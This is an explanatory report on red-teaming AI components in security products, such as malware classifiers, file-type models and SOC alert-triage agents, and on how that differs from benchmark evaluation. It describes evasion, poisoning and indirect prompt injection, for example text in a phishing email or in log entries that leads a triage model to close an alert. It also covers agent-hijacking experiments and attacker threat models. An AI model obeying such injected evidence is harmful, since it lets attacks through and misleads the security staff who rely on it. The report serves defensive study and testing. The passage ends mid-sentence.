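# Red-teaming AI components inside security products, and how it differs from model evaluation

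## Where models sit in security products

A security product is software that detects, blocks or ranks threats, such as an antivirus program, an email filter or the console where a company's security staff sort alerts. A file or message passes through several stages inside the product, and at some of them a machine-learning model makes the decision. Much of the material these models judge comes from attackers, who can keep changing it until they get the decision they want. Product red-teaming tests for this by attacking an AI component through the product that contains it, to reach a result a real attacker would want, such as a malicious file in an employee's inbox. Model evaluation measures a model without the product around it, on a fixed set of tasks or prompts.

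### The route of an email attachment

Suppose someone sends a company's accounts department a PDF that looks like an invoice but contains malicious code. A typical product handles it in the following stages, though real products add some, drop some and run others in parallel.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The raw message | Headers, body text, links, the attachment | Nearly everything, apart from headers that receiving servers add |
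| Signature check | The attachment | A match with known malware, or none | The whole file |
| File-type identification | Bytes from the file | A type, and with it a choice of scanner | The whole file, including its name |
| Specialised classifier | The file, or numbers computed from it | A score | The file, and through it the numbers |
| Verdict | The score and a threshold | Deliver, hold or examine further | Nothing directly |
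| Alert | The verdict and facts about the message | A record in the security team's queue | The subject line, file name and links in the record |
| Triage | The alert and the evidence behind it | Harmless, needs a person, or needs action now | Much of the evidence |
| Action | The triage decision | A closed alert, a deleted message, a computer cut off from the network | Nothing directly |

Parsing separates the message's headers from its body, decodes the attachment and unpacks archives. Some mail is rejected before this stage. Microsoft's documentation for its email filter, Defender for Office 365, describes two earlier phases. One blocks mail from network addresses and domains with a bad reputation, and the other checks whether senders are who they claim to be. Microsoft acknowledges that attackers now get past the address and domain checks fairly easily. Parsing can also fail, for example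 when the attachment is a password-protected archive. The later stages may then have nothing to analyze, and the product must either let the item through (fail open) or hold it (fail closed).

A signature is a pattern that identifies malware someone has already seen. It may be a short run of bytes, or a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the whole file. Checking for a match is fast and takes little computation, and signatures are easy to share: when Microsoft's filter detects a malicious attachment, it adds the file's hash to a shared reputation list, which blocks the same file across all of Office 365. But a file that nobody has seen before matches no signature. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker with a new file gets past this stage.

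Files that the signatures miss go on to slower, more careful scanners, each specialised for one kind of file, such as PDFs, Windows programs or scripts. As Nasr and colleagues explain, running the most advanced classifiers over every file would cost a large email service too much, so it first identifies each file's type and then sends the file to the matching scanner. The file's name is a poor guide because the sender chose it, and *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) adds that the other built-in marks of a file's type can be missing or fake. The paper's solution is a small neural network, also called Magika, which Google runs in Gmail and elsewhere. It takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and returns the most probable of 113 types in about six milliseconds. Google's researchers measured an average F1 score of 99% on 1.2 million test files.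 (For PDFs, for example, F1 combines the share of files labelled PDF that really are PDFs with the share of PDFs that get that label.) Some of the test files came from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines over each upload, and from these the researchers kept only files that no engine had flagged as malicious.

Many of the specialised classifiers work on features, which are numbers that software computes from a file, such as its size, the number of scripts in it, or how random its bytes look. Researchers call the numbers a model receives the feature space, and the real files, packets or messages behind them the problem space. An attacker works in the problem space and can shift the numbers by editing the file, but only to values that some working file can produce. Developers need many files labelled malicious or harmless to train such a classifier. The public research dataset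 *EMBER2024* (2025) contains feature vectors and labels for more than 3.2 million files in six formats. The trained classifier returns a score, often between 0 and 1, which is higher the more a file resembles the malicious ones in its training data.

Some products also open the attachment in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does. Microsoft's filter does this for Defender for Office 365 customers to catch threats that no signature covers. Unlike the other stages, which examine the file's bytes, a sandbox examines its behaviour, which the attacker also designed.

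### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A score is not yet a decision. The product compares the score *s* with a threshold *t* and holds the file if *s* ≥ *t*. It can then go wrong in two ways. In a missed detection, or false negative, the product lets a threat through as harmless: the fake invoice lands in the inbox. In a false alarm, or false positive, it treats a harmless item as a threat: a real invoice sits in quarantine and the supplier goes unpaid. The threshold at which a detector runs is its operating point, and it fixes the trade between the two errors:

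- detection rate at *t* = the share of malicious files with *s* ≥ *t*
- false-alarm rate at *t* = the share of harmless files with *s* ≥ *t*

Lowering *t* either raises these rates or leaves them unchanged. Plotting them against each other for every possible *t* gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An operating point is one point on that curve.

An example with invented figures shows why choosing a threshold is difficult. A company receives a million attachments a month, of which 1,000 are malicious. With the threshold at 0.9, its detector catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly holds 0.1% of the harmless ones, which makes 50 missed detections and 999 false alarms. With the threshold at 0.5, it catches 99% and wrongly holds 1%, which makes 10 missed detections and 9,990 false alarms. The lower threshold stops 40 more malicious files but blocks about 9,000 more harmless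 ones, and only about one held file in eleven is malicious. Because most files are harmless, even a small false-alarm rate produces a long queue. Few companies will tolerate that for long, so they tend to set the threshold high. This helps an attacker, whose file can still look suspicious as long as its score falls just under *t*.

### From verdict to action

Microsoft quarantines email with suspected malware by default. Its filter can also remove messages from mailboxes after delivery if later information shows they are malicious, so an initial missed detection is not always final.

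When something needs attention, the product sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors and responds to the organisation's alerts. Alerts often pass through a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects and searches the organisation's logs. If the file has reached a laptop, endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which monitors individual computers for malicious behaviour, may add its own alerts. An alert usually repeats details of what triggered it, such as the subject line, file name, link or command, so text chosen by the attacker appears in a tool that the security staff trust.

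Triage means deciding which alerts or files are harmless, which need a person, and which need action now. Much of it is tedious. According to Microsoft's own figures, cited in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), 90% of the emails users report as phishing are harmless, and an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that one is.

Vendors have begun to give this work to language models. According to an outline on Microsoft's community site, the company's phishing triage agent starts when a user reports a suspicious email. The model analyses and classifies the message, the agent adds threat intelligence and explains the verdict, and then it escalates or resolves the case based on severity and confidence. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that an alert triage agent from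 Microsoft was generally available by November 2026, and that security teams had to approve high-impact actions in the automated playbooks that came with it. Microsoft lists the resolution of false alarms among the agent's outputs, and closing an alert can be the action that matters to an attacker, even though it may not sound high-impact.

### Classifiers, language models and the attacks on them

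The models along this route are either classifiers or language models. Classifiers, such as the file-type model and the malware scanner, take an input in a fixed form and return a label or a score, which a rule outside the model turns into a decision. Language models read evidence and write a judgement. Microsoft's triage agent, for instance, records its verdict and reasoning in ordinary sentences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work on attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly distinguishes predictive from generative AI, and observes that predictive systems still dominate industrial use.

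The usual attack on a classifier is evasion, which means changing a malicious input so that the model classifies it as harmless but the input still works as the attacker intended. For example, an attacker can pad a malware file so that it scores under the threshold and still runs. An input modified so that a model misclassifies it in use is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues describe real ones from a commercial phishing webpage detector. Attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the detector marked the pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts.

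Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns images, where the altered image must look unchanged to a person. Nasr and colleagues point out that this condition matters little for malware. Nobody judges a malicious program by looking at it, so a file with a thousand altered bytes serves an attacker as well as one with ten, provided it still runs.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker influences a model through the data or labels used to train or update it. In an early experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training set, and the filter then blocked more legitimate mail. This kind of attack doesn't help any single spam message get through, but owners switch off a filter that raises enough false alarms.

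Language models have a further weakness because they receive both instructions and evidence as text, so a piece of evidence can work as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that a language model will read, worded so that the model takes it as an instruction. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scammer who sends an email with hidden text that causes an email-summarising assistant to show the user a malicious link. In a triage product, the attacker would target the verdict, for example with a line in a phishing email that leads the model to close the alert. Microsoft describes its phishing agent as assessing the meaning of an email's content and inspecting its links and files, all of which the sender controls.

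### Where the word “red-teaming” comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the practice to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems and looked for weaknesses to repair. In the 1990s, "tiger teams" of hired experts did much the same for other organisations. Later red teams also deceived staff and tested physical access, alongside the technical attacks.

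When applied to AI, the term "red-teaming" narrowed and became associated with prompting models. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, attributes the change largely to the Generative AI Red Team competition, which the White House co-hosted at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. Thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models by typing prompts. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. Prominent announcements that expert "red teams" had tested systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 strengthened the association. Prompts are also an easy way for people to test a model without access to its inner workings.

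CSET objects that this usage drops much of the term's meaning in computer security, where a red team emulates an actual attack. Prompting a chatbot until it misbehaves is closer to stress testing. The usage also favours safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defending a system against malicious actors), and it excludes AI systems that do not take natural language as input, such as malware classifiers. CSET acknowledges that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had each described a broader practice. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues is also broader, covering any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods.

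Microsoft officially established its AI red team in 2018. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who are members of the team, recall that at first it mainly looked for conventional security vulnerabilities and ran evasion attacks against classical machine-learning models. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and the team's operations turned increasingly to harmful content. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and it was still testing for data theft and remote code execution.

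## What a model evaluation measures and what a product test measures

When a company considers buying a triage assistant, the vendor may quote a benchmark score for the assistant's language model, and a red team may report how it got the assistant to close an alert about a phishing email. The two tests differ in six ways.

| | Model evaluation | Product red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Thing under test | A model, perhaps with a few tools | The product as a customer runs it, with its filters, thresholds, permissions and staff |
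| Who chooses the inputs | The evaluator, before the test starts | The tester, in the role of an attacker, as the test goes on |
| Whether the tester adapts | No. Every model gets the same items | Yes. Each attempt builds on the product's last response |
| What counts as failure | An answer that differs from the label | The attacker gets what they wanted, such as a malicious file in an inbox |
| What the result looks like | A score | A path to harm that others can reproduce |
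| How long it stays valid | For that model version, and as a yardstick until new models have seen the items in training or all score near the top | Until the vendor changes the product or attackers find a new technique |

A model error and a product failure are different events. Suppose a classifier gives a malicious file a score of 0.85. An evaluation that counts any score above 0.5 as malicious marks this as correct, but a product that only holds files scoring 0.9 or higher delivers the file. If the classifier instead gives the file a score of 0.2, the evaluation marks this as wrong, but the product still blocks the file if it matches a signature.

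*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an idea of how much it matters to adapt attacks to the model being tested. CAISI staff tested an agent that did simulated office work and encountered malicious instructions in the emails and files it read. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks against the same model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used in developing them. Testing with only the ready-made attacks would have understated the success rate by a factor of about seven. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from October 2024, so neither rate describes current products.

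A reproducible path shows that a particular harm is possible, but it provides little evidence of how many other paths exist. A red team that finds no path hasn't shown that the product has none. With language models, how often a path works also matters, because the same input can produce different outputs. When CAISI's staff tried each of five attacker tasks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

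Results from model evaluations and product tests both go out of date. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security vendor SentinelOne, reports that scores on early multiple-choice security tests clustered near the top until they no longer distinguished one model from another. A product can change much faster than a benchmark. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) describes a new malware family that gets past a product's static checks, which examine a file without running it, until the vendor adds a signature or updates the classifier. A red team's finding about that family would then be out of date.

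### ALERT-BENCH, an evaluation without an attacker

Many benchmarks for security language models give the model the evidence. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), from Meta and CrowdStrike, uses multiple-choice questions to test malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. SentinelLABS objects that this leaves out the hardest part of an analyst's job, deciding what to ask and where to look.

ALERT-BENCH tests alert triage systems that have access to a working SIEM. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of public computer and network logs, with attack events labeled, through the SIEM, which raised alerts on both attacks and routine activity. They sampled 1,247 of these alerts, of which 225 came from attacks and 1,022 were harmless. The triage system receives one alert and no other evidence. It can query the SIEM with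 four search tools and look up which computer is which, but it cannot see the labels. It must then either dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising a language model's work, all with the same tools and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts it dismissed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then a decision in one pass | 91 (40%) |
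| ReAct | Each search result guides the next search | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then self-criticism and a revised decision | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions and a revised decision | 158 (70%) |

(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow by arithmetic from other figures in the paper.)

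The simplest approach did best and used the fewest tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge. It used about 5,000 per alert, compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. Self-Refine's self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The researchers also read the records of all 6,235 investigations and found that the models tended to treat an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026, which might do better in all these respects.

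Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. It dismissed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts, but sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other approaches. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the debate between agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone reached an F1 score of 0.917 and the full system 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. The investigating agent's instructions include a warning that an empty search doesn't make an alert harmless, particularly for scanning and reconnaissance, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts were of roughly that kind. AIDA did nearly as well on a second scenario (F1 of 0.927), but that scenario came from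 the same family of recordings.

The "A" in AIDA stands for "adversarial", which here refers to the agent that challenges the verdict. Nobody attacked the system. The researchers acknowledge that it may decide wrongly if an attacker influences the evidence, and they recommend human review for high-impact decisions. A security team that wanted to install such a system would still have several questions:

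- What does the agent do with text that an attacker wrote for it? Web requests and user names end up in logs, and they can carry an indirect prompt injection.
- Can an attacker who knows about the empty-search weakness arrange to leave little for the agent to find?
- Can an attacker set off so many alerts that the budget or the analysts' patience runs out?
- What happens when the agent gives no usable answer? The product may fail open and close the alert, or fail closed and add it to the queue.
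- Does a dismissal close the alert for good, or does a person check some of them?
- Which attacks never raise an alert at all? ALERT-BENCH starts from an alert, so it has nothing to say about these.
- How does the agent cope with another organisation's logs and detection rules?
- How many escalations would be real attacks at realistic proportions? In the benchmark, 18% of alerts came from attacks and about 19 in 20 of AIDA's escalations were correct. If only one alert in a thousand came from an attack, the same error rates would make about one escalation in 13 correct.

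A larger benchmark could settle the last two. Most of the others depend on what an attacker does or on how a particular customer has set up the product.

### Larger systems and active attackers

Tests can cover anything from a bare model to a complete product. ALERT-BENCH goes beyond a typical model evaluation because it tests an agent with tools and a live SIEM. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, publishes internal test results that score language models from 1 to 10 on separate features of its product, and advises against any model that scores 5 or below on a feature. Elastic's scoring is closer to a product test than a multiple-choice exam is, but not as close as ALERT-BENCH's live investigations would be if they ran in a customer's own SOC.

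Product red-teaming needs both a complete product and an attacker who adapts, and some tests have only one of these. Public comparisons of antivirus products test complete products without an active attacker. According to *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), they report detection rates and false alarms on closed sets of malicious and harmless files, but not how well a product withstands files altered to evade it. Other tests have determined attackers but no real product. CAISI's experiment took place in a simulated office, and CAISI also helped analyse a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models.

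Microsoft's red team makes a similar distinction. One of the eight lessons in the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking", for two reasons. A benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, whereas new capabilities may bring harms nobody has thought of. The risk also depends on where a model is used, since the same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another. Their lesson concerns harmful content more than missed malware, so it applies slightly differently to security products. The harms there are mostly familiar, such as a missed threat or a legitimate invoice that gets blocked, but new ways of causing them keep appearing, and a fixed benchmark contains only those its makers knew about.

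Majumdar and colleagues divide red-teaming into two levels. Micro-level, or model, red-teaming looks for a model's limits and unexpected behaviour before deployment. Macro-level, or system, red-teaming covers the whole life of an AI system in seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. During deployment it examines, for example, updates and what happens when they fail, and at retirement it checks what becomes of the stored data. Product red-teaming falls between these levels because it covers much more than the model but usually starts once there is a product to attack.

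The paper recommends that system-level and model-level testers share their findings with each other. If the system-level work shows that an assistant can delete messages without approval, the model-level testers should concentrate on whether text in a message can trigger a deletion. If they find that it can, the system's owners should reconsider the permission. The paper also treats red-teaming as one part of a wider programme of testing and validation. Its proposals are based on argument and on experience from computer security, and it reports no trial of them.

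### Testing models on one's own work

A SOC choosing a language model can do much of the evaluation itself. *Choose your fighter*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, describes a method for doing this. Cisco sells security products and used its own data and scoring.

Talos tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each combination examined six hours of company network logs, about 80,000 records in 20 formats, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that the logs were synthetic. The logs were synthetic, so higher scores were more accurate. Talos ran each combination up to five times. In each run, it tested the combination in four roles, such as threat hunter and network analyst, and averaged the four scores.

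GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort had the best median score, 96.25, but a set of four reviews took 34 minutes and cost about $55. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scored 58.25 in just over three minutes for 39 cents. More reasoning did not reliably raise scores, and Luna's fell as its effort rose. The threat hunter role typically scored five points above the detection engineer role with the same model and settings, so Talos regards the prompt as part of the system. Some models often gave no usable answer. At its highest effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the required format in 15 of 29 attempts, and safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts with Anthropic's Fable.

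The experiment has a serious weakness as a measure of skill because every dataset was synthetic. A model that called everything synthetic would have scored 100. Without real logs for comparison, the results can't distinguish a model that reads logs well from one that tends to call any log synthetic. The task also differs from triage, although Talos chose it because it uses many of the same tools and techniques.

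The selection method is more reliable than the ranking. Talos compares the candidates on score, cost, time and how far their worst run falls below their median. It discards every candidate that another one matches or beats on all four measures, leaving the Pareto frontier. The SOC then sets a minimum score and maximum values for the other three measures, removes the candidates that fail any of them, and chooses among the rest by its own priorities. Talos advises organisations to run representative cases from their own work several times with the prompts and tools they intend to use, record how often they get a usable answer, and repeat the exercise when models or prices change.

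This makes the evaluation resemble the customer's product much more closely, but it still doesn't include an attacker. For instance, the rate of usable answers shows how often a model fails on ordinary logs, but an attacker might be able to make it fail more often.

### What model evaluation is good for

Model evaluation is cheap and needs far less human effort than red-teaming. At the costs Tsegai and colleagues report, running all 1,247 alerts through a triage system takes between about $20 and $136 in model fees, and a machine can do it overnight.

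A model evaluation is also repeatable, which makes comparisons possible. Every approach in ALERT-BENCH investigated the same alerts, so the researchers could compare decisions one by one and check which differences were larger than chance. They also ran AIDA on the same 300 alerts with five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The F1 scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.952, and a model with 9 billion parameters scored highest, ahead of others with 70 and 120 billion. A red team that attacks one product at a time and changes its attacks as it goes would struggle to produce such a ranking.

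A poor score can save the cost of a red team, because there is little point in paying people to mislead an assistant that already dismisses 40% of attack alerts when nobody is trying to mislead it. A good score is a reason to test further, and the remaining errors suggest where to look. All five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts, 20 of which came from scans of WordPress websites. These scans and the empty-search problem are two specific things for a red team to try on a product that works in a similar way.

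Bullwinkel and colleagues consider benchmarks and red-teaming complementary, and note that problems their team discovers can inform new benchmarks. Once an attack becomes a fixed test, the vendor can run it against every later version with little effort.

### Errors in both directions

A model's score can make a product look worse than it is. *SLIFER* (2024) describes an experimental Windows malware detector that runs several kinds of analysis in sequence and stops as soon as one raises an alarm. When the researchers added content to malicious files to evade detection, signatures blocked some of these files more often than behavioural analysis did, because the alteration left recognisable bytes. Someone who tested only the behavioural model would have counted evasions that the complete detector prevented.

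Other alterations had the opposite effect and stopped signatures from recognising malware they would otherwise have caught. Some signatures match only files within certain size limits, and the added content pushed the files outside those limits. An attack on a classifier can therefore also get malware past a stage that contains no machine learning.

The order of the stages matters too. Ponte and colleagues built a detector called OBELISK from public information about commercial products, whose actual designs are largely secret. Files that match no signature go to a static classifier with two thresholds. It blocks files that score above the upper threshold, releases those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a sandbox, where another model classifies them by their behaviour. This saves a great deal of computing, since the sandbox takes seconds per file. But if an attacker gets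 a file's score below the lower threshold, the sandbox never runs it, however good the behavioural model is. The researchers found that this filtering gave attackers more opportunities to evade detection, and that attackers who knew more about the whole system evaded it more effectively.

Behavioural models can also be useful despite modest scores. Ponte and colleagues note that they often do worse than static classifiers when researchers test each alone. But a behavioural model used as the last stage is worth having if it catches some of what the others have missed. Its score on a general collection of malware doesn't show whether it can, because it receives only the files that earlier stages couldn't settle. For this reason, *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* recommends testing either the whole sequence or each component on the files it would actually receive.

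Some failures don't involve the model. Microsoft's red team examined a video-processing application built on generative AI and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video file to make the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an environment without network access.

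## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

Before a red team attacks a product, it has to decide which attacker to imitate. A stranger who can only email a company has fewer options than a customer who runs the same product on a spare computer, so the two call for different tests. A threat model puts these assumptions about the attacker in writing. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues note that research papers usually describe an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They object that these descriptions tend to cover only the model, when a real attacker has to get past the whole system. They want threat models to cover every component and estimate the attack's cost.

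*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raised a similar doubt about the usual research definition of robustness, under which a neural network is robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of altered test items. According to the paper, it was unclear how that standard applied to deployed systems, where attackers also have other methods.

### What the attacker wants

Attacks on a security product can serve several goals, and an attack success rate means little until the tester names one.

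| Goal | Example | What a tester could count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | An email filter delivers a malicious attachment | The file reaches the inbox and still works |
| Downgraded alert | A triage assistant rates a real intrusion as low priority | No analyst opens the alert within a day |
| Flood of false alarms | Harmless traffic sets off thousands of alerts | Analysts fall behind, or the owner switches the detector off |
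| Harmful automatic response | The product cuts a healthy server off from the network | The server goes offline without anyone's approval |

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) sorts attackers' goals by whether they harm integrity, availability or confidentiality. A missed detection harms integrity, because the product keeps working normally for everyone except the attacker. A large number of false alarms harms availability. Attacks that copy a model or reveal its training data harm confidentiality. Copying a security product's model may be only a first step, since the attacker can then rehearse other attacks on the copy in private.

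An attacker can also succeed when the model gives the right answer. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack that exploited the software preparing pictures for an image-recognition model. The software changed what the picture showed, and the model correctly labelled the changed picture. In another experiment, researchers made real autonomous cars stop by showing them flat "phantom" figures. Their detectors worked as designed, since the developers had tuned them to prioritize human silhouettes. An attacker could similarly provoke a genuine alert, knowing that the product will respond by disconnecting a server the company needs.

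### What the attacker knows and can reach

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker's knowledge as θ = (*D*, *X*, *g*, *w*), where *D* is the training data, *X* the feature set, *g* the learning algorithm and *w* the model's parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. One with limited knowledge knows some of them and estimates the rest, for example by collecting malware to stand in for the vendor's training data. Even an attacker with "zero knowledge" has a rough idea of the features, such as whether the product examines files without running them.

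The more common labels are white-box, for attacks with full knowledge of the model, and black-box, for attacks that rely only on observing its outputs or a substitute model. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers use these labels inconsistently. One paper's white-box attacker knows the training data, another's does not, and a third paper calls an attacker without the training data "gray-box". Papers also often leave unclear whether the box is the model or the whole system. An attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the software that prepares its inputs has only limited knowledge of the product. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the labels and stating, for each component, whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of it and whether they can read from it or write to it.

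The feedback an attacker gets matters as much as what they already know. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using the classifiers that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The first layer also blocks the rapid series of test posts that many published black-box attacks depend on.

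The term "black-box" can also make an attacker sound weaker than they are. By the usual definition, a company's email filter is a black box both to a stranger who sends a message and hears nothing back and to someone who has bought the same filter. But the buyer can keep submitting files and checking the verdicts until one gets through, and the eventual victim has no record of these tests. In June 2026 the security vendor Sophos reported on an AI-assisted evasion lab.

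An attacker who buys a security product may still have to wait for its verdicts. The phishing detector in one of the case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues shows its output only to subscribers. An attacker would have to subscribe, fetch their own phishing page, and wait for the vendor's servers to recognise it and add it to a blocklist. A scanner that runs entirely on the customer's computer would return a verdict at once. A threat model should therefore record which parts of the product an attacker can obtain and how much each verdict reveals. It should also record whether the vendor receives copies of the files that customers scan, because the attacker's tests could then reveal the attack to the vendor.

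Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how much access outsiders have to their AI projects. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI answered at least part of the questionnaire, each describing one project. In 4.1% of the projects, an outsider could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as white-box evasion requires. In 34.6%, an outsider could submit inputs, whether or not they could also obtain the model.

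Respondents tended to allow outsiders either few or no queries, or an unlimited number. About 37% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet 8 of the 11 black-box attacks in a survey that the researchers used for comparison needed a number in that range. A further 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see the model's outputs. Such an attacker must develop the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on this.

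These figures describe AI projects in general. Only about one respondent in seven worked for a cybersecurity company, and a quarter skipped at least one of the questions about access. Security products probably differ. An email filter, for example, has to accept messages from anybody. It resembles the 7.4% of projects that accept inputs but show no outputs if the attacker is an outside sender, though it may resemble the projects that don't limit queries if the attacker is a subscriber.

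### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders both act on costs and benefits. An attack is likely if the attacker can expect to gain a lot with little effort. The risk to the defender depends on that likelihood and on the damage a successful attack would do, and a countermeasure is worth building only if the risk justifies its cost. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed, 27% did not mention costs.

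Researchers who do measure an attacker's effort often count queries, which can mislead. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each of seven detectors would rate them as probably harmless, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, and the one that used the fewest queries won.

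| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | |
| Third | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners' attack used far fewer queries than the fourth team's, but it relied on much more expertise and probably more labour. The winners waited to see how their rivals did, so the 42 days overstate the work. A criminal with a private copy of a detector might willingly run 10,000 queries to save a week of a specialist's time.

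In a 2022 Twitter discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security vendor Sophos, said that engineering a tool to produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common costs an attacker more than optimising an adversarial example. He also asked why a vendor should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

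Raff, Benaroch and Farris similarly argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for models that withstand adversarial attacks, since current protections are costly and make the models less accurate. Raff works for CrowdStrike, which sells security products. But their argument is about applications in general, and is harder to apply to a malware scanner, which receives input from attackers every day.

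### From numbers back to a working file

An attacker who knows a model can calculate which numbers would change its decision, but then has to produce a file that has those numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues set out this difficulty formally. Let *z* be a real object, such as a file, and let φ be the feature mapping, which computes the model's input from it, so that φ(*z*) = *x*. The classifier calculates a score *hᵢ*(*x*) for each class *i* and chooses the class with the highest score. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the numbers that minimises

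*fₜ*(*x* + δ) = max over *i* ≠ *t* of *hᵢ*(*x* + δ) − *hₜ*(*x* + δ)

where *t* is the class the attacker wants, such as "harmless". The attack succeeds if the result is below zero, which means that *t* has beaten every other class. A set of constraints, Ω, limits which changes count. For instance, a feature may be allowed to rise but not to fall.

For software, φ usually has no inverse, because many different files can share the same numbers and some combinations of numbers correspond to no file.

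A toy filter for short notes shows how this happens. The filter counts the words in a note, *w*, and the number of different words, *d*. It calculates a score *s* = *w* − 2*d* + 4 and holds the note if *s* ≥ 0. The note "red blue green" has three words, all different, so *x* = (3, 3) and *s* = 1, and the filter holds it. In feature space, raising *d* to 4 and leaving *w* at 3 gives *s* = −1, which would get the note released, but no such note can exist because a three-word note has at most three different words.

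The closest the writer can come to this change is to add a new word, such as "gold". This raises *d* to 4 as intended but also raises *w* to 4, so *s* = 0 and the filter still holds the note. Adding a second new word, "pink", gives (5, 5) and *s* = −1, so the note gets through. The evasion took twice as many new words as the calculation in feature space suggested.

The unwanted rise in *w* is what Pierazzi and colleagues call a side-effect feature. If *T* is the edit to the real object, then

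φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. In the toy example, adding "gold" gives δ = (0, 1) and η = (1, 0). In real software, inserting one function call may mean bringing in other code that the call depends on, and each addition can change further features. The attacker often can't predict these effects, which may help the attack or hurt it.

Pierazzi and colleagues also require an attack to state four constraints on the edit:

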